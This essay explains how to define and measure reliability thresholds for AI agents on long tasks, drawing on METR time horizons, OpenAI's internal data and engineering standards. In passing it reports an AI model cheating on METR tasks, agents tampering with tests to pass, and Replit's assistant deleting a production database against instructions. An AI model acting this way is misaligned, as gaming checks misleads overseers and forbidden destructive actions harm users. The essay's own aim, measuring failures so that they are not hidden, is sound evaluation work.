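# Choosing reliability thresholds for AI agents on long tasks

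## What a reliability threshold says

A reliability threshold is a rule for how often, and how badly, a system may fail before someone refuses to rely on it for a job. Engineers have written such rules for aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and companies that deploy AI agents now need them too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through many steps without a person directing each one.

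Whether a success rate is high enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone checks the results. Suppose an agent completes half of a set of programming tasks that would each take a skilled engineer about two hours. That may be enough if an engineer reads every result and a failed run costs a few dollars. It is far too low if the agent edits a live customer database unchecked, and even much higher rates may be too low for that work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. In a January 2026 note published by METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, one of its researchers warned that a 50% success rate at some task length does not mean that every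 shorter task can be delegated. The researcher wrote that some work needs a success probability of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

Nobody could apply the rule "the agent must be 80% reliable" as it stands, although asking for a higher number is the natural response.

### What "80% reliable" leaves out

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents in commercial use, defines reliability as the chance that a system will run without failing for a set length of time under stated conditions. This is a standard engineering definition, taken from the IEEE, an engineering standards body. To use it, someone has to decide what a failure is and under what conditions to count it. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do this for AI agents in general. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, it can encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed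 in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. Their doubt seems right for agents in general, but a company can make these decisions for a specific job.

A reliability threshold has to start with the tasks it covers, because success on one kind of work is a poor guide to success on another. METR summarises an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a stated success rate. The researcher's note for METR puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Even "a two-hour programming task" is ambiguous. In METR's test suite, it means a task that takes two hours for a skilled person who has never seen the code, but it could take someone on the team much less time.

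The definition of failure can change the result even more. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught the model cheating on some attempts. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Failures also differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

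Requiring a higher success rate sharply reduces the length of task an agent can handle. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, could handle tasks of up to 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%.

An 80% reliability threshold might apply to the average over all tasks, to all but the hardest tenth of them, or to every task. It might also apply to the first attempt or to the best of several. If an agent succeeds on 42% of attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries about 80% of the time. "80% within three attempts" is therefore a much weaker requirement than "80% on the first attempt", and meeting it is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

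Any measured rate comes from a limited test. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A buyer who needed a four-hour horizon could not have told from this estimate whether the model had one.

With all six parts filled in (the tasks, the failures, the success level, the summary, the number of attempts and the confidence level), the vague rule might become:

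> The agent gets one attempt at each bug-fixing task, picked at random from those in our backlog that would take one of our engineers one to three hours. It must succeed on at least 80% of these tasks on average. An attempt succeeds if the code passes tests that the agent cannot see and a reviewer finds no changes outside the agreed files. Running out of time or tampering with the tests counts as a failure. If the agent deletes or exposes customer data even once, we reject it. The results must support the 80% figure at 95% confidence.

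A company could reasonably choose differently on every line of this rule, but two people who read it and watched the same test would usually agree on whether the agent had passed. The clause about customer data is separate from the 80% because an average would hide violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score for the same reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average.

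The company should also write the rule before it sees any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and keeping the measures separate instead of merging them into one score. Without a rule set in advance, a scorer could pick the definition of failure that gives the answer they want, as the GPT-5.6 Sol figures show.

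### The terms, with small numbers

A task is one self-contained piece of work with a definite test of success. An attempt is one try by an agent at a task, from a fresh start to the end; some researchers call this a "run" or "trial". A retry is another attempt at the same task after a failed one. If the agent notices halfway through that its code does not compile and fixes it, that is still the same attempt.

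Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

The single-attempt success rate is the share of first attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. Repeating each task gives a better estimate of it and also shows how the successes spread. Say an agent makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds this many times:

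10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 2, 0

The agent succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, an average of 70%. Its success rate on the median task is 85%. The 10th percentile is 20%, because one task in ten has a success rate below that. On the worst task, the rate is 0%. This agent would pass an 80% threshold if it applied to the median task, but fail if it applied to the average.

The success level describes the agent and is easy to confuse with the confidence level, which describes the test, when both are percentages. A test procedure with 95% confidence gives a bound that holds in at least 95% of repeated tests. Suppose an agent completes ten out of ten fresh tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would do that about 11% of the time, so the result does not support "at least 80%" at 95% confidence. Completing fourteen out of fourteen would, since an 80% agent does that only 4.4% of the time.

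The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that a single constant rate for each agent could explain METR's early results. If that rate is λ per hour, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without a failure is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

With λ = 0.35 per hour, the agent has about a 0.6% chance of failing in any minute of task length. It completes about 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The agent's half-life is two hours, meaning that each additional two hours of task length halves its chance of success.

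The formula is useful for rough estimates, but it assumes a constant hazard rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that the rate falls within a task. If half of all tasks have a hazard rate of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1, the agent gets through the first hour on 64% of tasks, and through the second hour on 75% of those that remain. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant in every task, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks and those that remain are mostly easy.

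Reading the curve as a record of what happens inside a task also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on an artificial task that a program could check step by step. An open reasoning model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer input. These were not agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is a good reason to use S(t) only to describe how success varies across tasks of different lengths.

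### An example agent

Nothing in S(t) tells a company whether the same tasks fail every time, and for retries that is what counts. So take the agent from the opening example and give it 90 two-hour tasks. It always succeeds on 30 of them, never succeeds on another 30, and succeeds on half of its attempts at the remaining 30. Its single-attempt success rate is

(30 × 1 + 30 × 0 + 30 × ½) / 90 = 45/90 = 50%

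The split follows METR's description of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The rate of exactly one half for the mixed third is a simplification. "Always" and "never" are also simplifications, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would succeed in all six runs more than half the time.

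Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that treats runs as independent, given the task's length, predicted about 60%.

GPT-5 is long out of date, so the example agent illustrates the arithmetic, not what current models can do in two hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

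An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at every one of the 90 tasks would have the same average success rate as the example agent. But a company that learns to recognise the example agent's 30 dependable tasks can delegate those and do the rest itself. This wouldn't work with the other agent, because it is equally reliable on every task, though repeated attempts would improve its results far more.

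### What a retry is worth

How useful a second attempt is depends on whether someone notices the failure, whether they can undo it, and whether a new attempt has a real chance of success.

A noticed failure is one that a check catches before anyone uses the result. A check is any test, reviewer or model that accepts or rejects the agent's output. Without a check, people receive the example agent's 45 expected failures along with its 45 successes and don't know which tasks to retry.

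Noticing a failure is not enough if the harm cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The failure was irreversible because a second attempt, even a perfect one, would not have restored the data. Some companies set up the work so that such failures are rare. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production*, one team described an agent that investigates faults but can only write bug reports for engineers to review. A bad report wastes an engineer's time, but the agent can write another. Other teams keep an agent's changes in a sandbox until they pass rule-based checks.

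The average success rate does not show how many failures a retry could correct. Rabanser and colleagues separate transient errors, which a retry can correct, from persistent ones that come from a systematic blind spot. On a first pass through the 90 tasks, the example agent should fail about 45 times, with 30 failures on the tasks it never completes and about 15 on those where it has an even chance. These failures may look alike from the outside, but retrying would not help with two-thirds of them.

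## Counting attempts and failures

The example agent's 45 failures are easy to count because its success rate on every task is given. For a real agent, a company has to work out the same figures from logs. It also has to decide how to treat attempts that an engineer rescued halfway through, that ended when a server crashed, or that passed the tests by editing them.

Suppose a company has a log of first attempts at 100 tasks. The agent succeeded alone on 50, succeeded with an engineer's help on 10 and produced a wrong result on 22. It ran out of time on six. On five it tampered with the tests and passed. A server crash ended four attempts, and nobody could establish how the last three turned out. The strictest count gives a success rate of 50%, and each more generous rule raises it:

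| Change to the strict count | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50/100 | 50% |
| Leave out unknown outcomes | 50/97 | 52% |
| Leave out server crashes | 50/96 | 52% |
| Leave out time-outs | 50/94 | 53% |
| Count cheating as success | 55/100 | 55% |
| Count assisted successes | 60/100 | 60% |
| Make all five changes | 65/87 | 75% |

A 70% threshold would accept or reject this agent depending on rules that the company may never have written down.

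### Which tasks, and which attempts

A log contains only the tasks that somebody chose to give the agent. If engineers learn which 30 of the example agent's 90 tasks are hopeless and stop delegating them, its success rate rises from 50% (45 of 90) to 75% (45 of 60), though the agent hasn't changed. Delegating selectively is sensible, but the 75% then applies only to the kinds of tasks the engineers still delegate. The company should record every task that arrives, including those it keeps for people, and describe how it chooses tasks for the test.

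Retries also distort the count. If the company gives the example agent one retry after each failure, the 45 retries should produce about 7.5 more successes, all on the tasks where the agent has an even chance. Pooling all 135 attempts gives a success rate of 39%, because the hard tasks now appear twice. Counting tasks completed on either attempt gives 58%. The single-attempt success rate is still 50%. METR avoids the pooling problem by launching six independent runs of every task, whatever happens in the first. A company that can't afford six runs per task should at least number the attempts and report the first ones separately.

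The company also has to decide where an attempt begins. If an engineer tries four sets of instructions that fail and a fifth that works, the log may show one success, but the agent has had five attempts. The company can leave out the first four if it is testing the agent with instructions it has already settled on, but it should develop those instructions on other tasks. METR does this with the software around the model, which its staff choose and adjust on a small development set before they run the main test.

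### Attempts that do not end cleanly

A full METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs and should in theory take about a day. It actually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Restarting makes sense for METR, which wants to measure the model. A company also needs to know how often the whole service fails, since a customer whose refund never arrives doesn't care whether a server or the agent was at fault. It can report both success rates, here 50% for the service and 52% for the agent. If the agent caused a crash, for example by filling the disk, the crash counts as the agent's failure.

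Whoever decides whether a fault was outside the agent's control should not know whether the attempt succeeded. Otherwise they will tend to look for such faults only among the failures. Say a reviewer finds that a slow network affected six of the 22 wrong results and removes them, which raises the success rate to 53%. If the network was equally slow during 12 of the successes, removing all 18 attempts gives 38 successes out of 82, or 46%.

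Whether to count a time-out as a failure depends on what the threshold is for. METR limits each run's time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. There is good reason to raise a limit that was too low when measuring what a model can do, but someone with a deadline and a budget should count the time-out as a failure.

Cheating takes the most human effort to count. METR flags suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. Their decisions can matter more than anything else in the evaluation, as the two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. But a cheat that nobody flags still counts as a success, so a company should also read a random sample of the unflagged successes. If two of 40 are cheats, it should expect about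 5% of the rest to be cheats too.

Some failures are found only after the attempt is over. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made further fixes later that month, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A count closed on October 6 would have included the three as successes. A company needs a follow-up period, perhaps 30 days for code, during which it reclassifies a success as a failure if someone finds a fault. It should give every agent the same follow-up period before comparing them, or the newest one will look better only because its faults have had less time to appear.

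Human help also needs a definition. The Rundown AI recounts an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If company policy requires approval for every change, the engineer's "yes" is part of the normal process and the agent has succeeded alone. If the engineer replies that the fix would break something else and explains how to avoid it, the agent has had help. That attempt should count as a failure under a threshold for unattended work, but it can count as a success under one for supervised work if the company also records how many minutes the engineer spent.

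### When the answer key is wrong

All of these rules depend on the success test being correct. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, has agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and scores them largely by comparing the final state of a database with a recorded correct answer. Researchers who reviewed its 50 airline tasks found flaws in 24.

Errors on that scale can make a score almost meaningless. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the 26 sound tasks would have a measured success rate of 42% if the other 24 tests rejected every answer, and 90% if they accepted every answer. Real flaws are likely to be a mixture of the two. They can also change which of two agents looks better, because an agent gets credit when its mistake matches one in the answer key. Even a few bad labels would make a 99% success rate hard to prove.

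A company can find many of these errors with little effort by looking first at tasks where several good agents all fail or all give the same "wrong" answer. It should then have a person do a sample of the other tasks, because checking only the failures would remove the errors that lowered agents' scores and leave those that raised them. When the company corrects a task, it has to rescore every earlier attempt, or it will be comparing agents scored on different versions of the task.

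The success test also says nothing about how bad a failure was. A simple scheme might have four classes:

1. The attempt wasted time or money but changed nothing.
2. It left something that staff had to repair.
3. It caused harm that they could not repair.
4. It would have caused such harm, but a safeguard or a person stopped it.

The last class is easy to leave out because nothing happened, but the same safeguard might not stop the next attempt. Staff should assign a class to every attempt, including the successes. Suppose that in two of its 50 successful attempts, the agent fixed the bug but also copied customer records to a public folder. The tests alone would show 50 successes and no problem. If those two attempts don't count as successes, the success rate falls to 48%, and the company has two serious incidents to investigate.

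### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

OpenAI has applied rules like these to its own researchers' use of coding agents. For its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether other agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

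The company counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but those tasks may not be typical. Code that a team adopts leaves a clear trace, while a researcher who gives up on an agent's work may close the window and leave none. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, excluding the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The classifier can also accept wrong results, which would add to this uncertainty.

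OpenAI also counted a task as successful if a person had stepped in to help. Among successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, over half had at least one intervention. An agent with a 60% success rate by this measure on tasks of this length would therefore have completed fewer than 30% of them without help.

A second OpenAI report, in November, gave the success rate without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the October rate at 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI had changed its method since September, so the difference between the two reports' figures doesn't measure how much human help raised the rate.

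Average success rates can hide large differences between types of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A team that did equal amounts of both would see an average of 52%, which is far from the rate for either type. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, concludes from the lower figure that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That claim is too strong, because the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher helped.

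Better agents probably account for much of the rise in success rates since March, but these figures are not enough to determine how much. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI both relay OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers had stopped delegating half of the shorter tasks, and agents would have failed every one of those, the success rate would have risen from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. To explain the rise on longer tasks the same way, researchers would have had to drop 63% of them, again only ones that agents would have failed. Researchers are unlikely to predict failures that accurately, and in September OpenAI reported that they were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would tend to lower success rates.

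According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The figure is a share of all work, weighted by how long people would take and based partly on Claude's own ratings. It can rise because people delegate more, even if the agent fails just as often, so comparing it with OpenAI's 46% would be a mistake.

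### Minutes inside the companies, hours on benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to dispute the best-known forecasts of AI progress. He compares 80% time horizons inside the two companies with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolation converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style time horizon. For the best models as of September 1, it gives 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

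Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matches each company's internal data with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which is a fairer comparison but still a very large gap. The 26.7-hour figure was also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. METR's method fits a logistic curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Placing October's 46% and 35% at the middle of their bands on that scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives

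p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/2.2)^0.66)

where *t* is the task length in hours. The 50% time horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% time horizon is about 16 minutes. So Naam's figure for OpenAI is about what the company's own rates imply. The Google figure rests on Naam's reading of the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's rates cannot confirm it.

The check also shows how fragile the result is. Both bands have success rates far below 80%, so the 80% time horizon depends on extrapolating the curve to tasks a tenth as long. The constant-hazard formula, fitted to the 46% alone, would put that horizon at 49 minutes. But the formula fits poorly, predicting 21% success on tasks twice as long, where OpenAI found 35%. A mixture of easy and hopeless tasks would also produce such a gentle decline.

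This is why the objection about impossible tasks, one of those Naam answers in an addendum, matters so much. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may have no solution, or may need access that the agent doesn't have. If these make up more than 20% of the total, no agent can reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. METR tries to fix broken tasks, while a log of real work keeps them. Suppose the same share of tasks was impossible in both bands and both months, and refit the curve to the rest:

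| Share of impossible tasks | 80% time horizon in March | 80% time horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes |

Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but even if 30% of tasks were impossible, the horizon would still be far below the benchmark estimates. They matter more for Naam's other claim, that the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. The horizon grew by about 30% between March and October if no tasks were impossible, but more than doubled if 20% were. Changes in what researchers delegated could distort this growth in either direction.

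The rest of the gap probably reflects a difference in the work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, with all the instructions supplied and a success test that a computer can apply. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The human times may differ too. METR's estimates do not assume a researcher who knows the code. If OpenAI's do, a task it lists as 12 minutes might take METR's testers an hour. METR's November update included some open-ended work, with weak results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

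Naam accepts much of this, and argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because a computer can score them. The two sets of numbers can therefore both be accurate for their own tasks. Naam is right that a company can't use a benchmark horizon of many hours to determine how long a task it can delegate. The 12-minute figure is no better for that purpose, because it comes from extending a curve over a mixture of very different jobs. A company that wants to delegate 20-minute tasks should measure the success rate on its own 20-minute tasks.

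### Why interventions are a poor substitute for failures

Counting how often a person has to step in can be a misleading substitute for a success test, as it has been with self-driving cars. California's rules for testing them on public roads made companies report "disengagements", cases in which the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Each company had to judge for itself whether safety required a takeover.

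Suppose test drivers take control from a self-driving car 40 times in 10,000 miles. The company reviews the recordings and decides that 30 of the takeovers were harmless, because the driver was being cautious or wanted to take a different route. It reports 10 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. A stricter company with the same car and drivers might report all 40, or one per 250 miles, and look four times worse. The two companies could both be honest, because nobody can observe what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, and a simulation of it depends on assumptions that the company also chooses.

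Counting driver takeovers misses the failures that matter most, because a driver who doesn't notice a hazard doesn't take over. The count also depends heavily on where the company drives, since there are few chances to fail on an empty suburban road. Publishing the results as a ranking would give companies a reason to choose easy roads and their drivers a reason to wait longer before intervening.

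An engineer who supervises an AI agent is in the same position as the test driver. If managers judge a team by its intervention rate, the team can lower it by reading less of the agent's work or by calling corrections "clarifications". To prevent this, the company can log all messages people send during an attempt and have someone outside the team classify them under a written rule. It also needs to test the results of attempts where nobody intervened, because that is where unnoticed failures will be.

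## How thresholds are set for aircraft, machinery and self-driving cars

A company that can count its agent's failures still has to decide how many to accept. Engineers in other industries have long made this decision, and their methods differ because their products fail in different ways. Aviation regulators set lower limits for failures that would do more harm. Bearing makers state the age by which a tenth of their bearings will have failed. Lawmakers compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

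### Aircraft: stricter limits for worse failures

An airliner's entertainment screens can fail several times a year without endangering anyone. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, puts no limit on such failures and very strict limits on dangerous ones. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, classifies each failure by its effects and shows that its average probability per flight hour is low enough:

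| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

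Data on component failures are rarely precise, so for the two worst classes the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's systems together to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that no more than 100 could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

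The limit applies to each type of failure separately, so it permits more accidents overall than it seems to. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 90,000 hours flies 90 million hours in total. Over that time, one type of catastrophic failure at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening. If there were 100 such types, all at the limit, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average. The FAA does not treat the figures as accident targets, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

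A company can divide up its own total in the same way. Suppose its agent makes 20,000 attempts a year and it would tolerate one leak of customer data in five years, or one per 100,000 attempts. If its engineers can think of ten ways the agent might cause a leak, each gets a limit of one leak per million attempts. The weakness of this method is that the engineers' list may leave out the most likely cause of a leak. Aircraft engineers know what each part is for and can work through the ways it might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI agent.

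In addition to using probabilities, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. It makes rare exceptions for failures that any experienced person would agree could not happen. The FAA counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if one burst tyre could cut both of an aircraft's hydraulic lines, the loss of both counts as a single failure.

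Another problem is that a backup system can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. The manufacturer has to eliminate such unnoticed failures where it can. Where it can't, one accepted method is to inspect the backup often enough that the chance it is broken stays below 1 in 1,000. If the main system fails once per million hours, the chance of losing both is then about one in a billion per hour.

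The checks on an AI agent can fail unnoticed in the same way. A test suite that stopped running last month may report no errors, which looks the same as success. If a check breaks about once in three years, testing every day that it rejects a known bad result would keep the chance of relying on a broken check below 1 in 1,000.

The FAA also restricts averaging. If a failure can happen only during landing, its rate has to meet the limit for landings, so the manufacturer can't lower the rate by averaging in hours of cruising. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, 500 of which involve the payment system, and causes ten payment errors. Its payment error rate is 0.1% over all attempts but 2% over the 500 that could have caused one, and the threshold should apply to the 2%.

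### Machinery: failures per demand and failures per hour

Aircraft limits are all per flight hour, which would be a strange way to judge a smoke alarm. The alarm may wait for years, and what matters is whether it works when there is a fire. Electronic safety systems in factories and machines have a standard, IEC 61508, that deals with this by setting two kinds of target. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from a certification company, gives the standard's four "safety integrity levels":

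| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The first set of targets applies to systems that face no more than one demand a year, and the second to those that face more or work continuously. The two sets agree at the boundary. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 in 100 demands has a dangerous failure about once in 876,000 hours, which is close to one in a million per hour.

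*Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, hosted by the industrial controls maker Omron, explains how to find the required level. For a system that rarely has to act, the permitted chance of failure per demand is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every five years, and the owner would tolerate an explosion once in 1,000 years, the shut-off valve is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 200, which is level 2.

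An agent's failure rate per attempt is also a rate per demand, so its significance depends on the number of attempts. An agent that issues a wrong refund on 1 attempt in 10,000 will do so about once every three years if it handles ten requests a day, and about twice a day if it handles 20,000. A company that handles 20,000 requests a day and would tolerate only one wrong refund a month needs a rate of about 1 in 600,000.

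Nobody could claim a rate that low for a single safety system under IEC 61508. The standard's general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), set a lower limit on the claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per demand and 1 in a billion per hour. The committee behind the standard considered these limits about the best that complex systems could achieve. A company that needs a lower failure rate than its agent can support has to get the remaining reduction from another safeguard, such as a cap on refunds that the agent cannot change.

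The standard's treatment of software is a reason not to copy its numbers. Worn parts fail at random, but a software bug causes a failure every time the same conditions occur. The IEC accepts that the probability of such "systematic" failures generally cannot be quantified, yet a developer who meets all of the standard's requirements for a level may claim that level's failure rate. A safety integrity level for software is therefore mainly evidence of how carefully the developer built the software.

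This convention rests on decades of industrial experience with conventional software. No similar experience links how a company trains a language model to how often the resulting agent fails, and many of an agent's failures are systematic, like the example agent's on its 30 hopeless tasks. IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition keeps the two kinds of target and clarifies how AI fits into its scope, but largely refers to outside guidance. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. For now, a supplier that advertises an AI agent as "level 2" should have to explain its evidence.

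### Bearings: the age by which a tenth have failed

A bearing's mean life can badly mislead a buyer who wants to know when it will fail. If components have a constant hazard rate and a mean life of 1,000 hours, the share that survives to time *t* is exp(−*t*/1,000), so 1% fail by 10 hours, 10% by 105 hours, half by 693 hours and 63% by 1,000 hours. A minority of long-lived components raise the mean far above the life a cautious buyer could count on.

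Bearing makers quote the 10th percentile of bearing life, which 90% of bearings are expected to reach. ISO (2007), the international standard for rolling bearings, calls this the basic rating life. Zaretsky, Poplawski and Peters (1995), in *Comparison of Life Theories for Rolling-Element Bearings*, put it at about one-seventh of the mean life. They also note that in a group of 30 or more apparently identical bearings, the longest life can be 20 times the shortest.

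With a constant hazard rate, the 10th percentile would be about a tenth of the mean. Bearings do slightly better because their hazard rate rises with age, so fewer of them fail very early. Engineers describe this with the Weibull distribution, a more general form of the constant-hazard formula:

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^e)

Here η sets the time scale and *e* sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if *e* is 1, rises over time if *e* is greater and falls if it is smaller. A classic bearing theory uses *e* = 1.11, which means 10% of bearings fail within about one-seventh of the mean life. With *e* = 0.6 and the same mean of 1,000 hours, 10% would fail within 16 hours. If Ord is right that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on, the average amount of work it does before failing is an even worse guide to early failures than a bearing's mean life is.

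The choice of 90% was a business decision. *Rolling Bearing Life Prediction, Theory, and Application* (Zaretsky, 2013) traces it to Arvid Palmgren, an engineer at the Swedish bearing maker SKF. Palmgren argued in 1924 that a cost-effective design has to accept a few early failures, since most bearings would last much longer than their rated life and the rest could be replaced. This reasoning suits conveyor belts much better than helicopters, and ISO gives methods for calculating bearing life at other levels of reliability.

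A rating for one part also doesn't measure the reliability of a whole machine. If a gearbox has ten bearings that fail independently, each with a 90% chance of reaching the same rated life, the chance that all ten reach it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. An agent that does each stage of a ten-stage job with 90% reliability would have the same chance of finishing without an error.

### Aircraft structures: who takes the load when a part fails

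Palmgren's argument depends on how easily someone can fix a failure. A US aviation rule applies the same idea to material strength. Section 25.613 of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), specifies what strength manufacturers must assume for the material in an aircraft's structure, since strength varies from piece to piece. If the load passes through a single member whose failure would destroy the structure, they must assume a strength that the material has with 99% probability. If other members could safely carry the load, 90% is enough. Both figures require 95% confidence.

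Suppose an alloy's strength is normally distributed with a mean of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 20. Then 99% of pieces are stronger than about 453 megapascals, and 90% are stronger than about 474. If the manufacturer had estimated the same mean and standard deviation from only ten specimens, the confidence requirement would lower these values to about 420 and 453. A lone member made from a thoroughly tested alloy can therefore have the same design strength, about 453 megapascals, as a redundant member made from an alloy tested only ten times.

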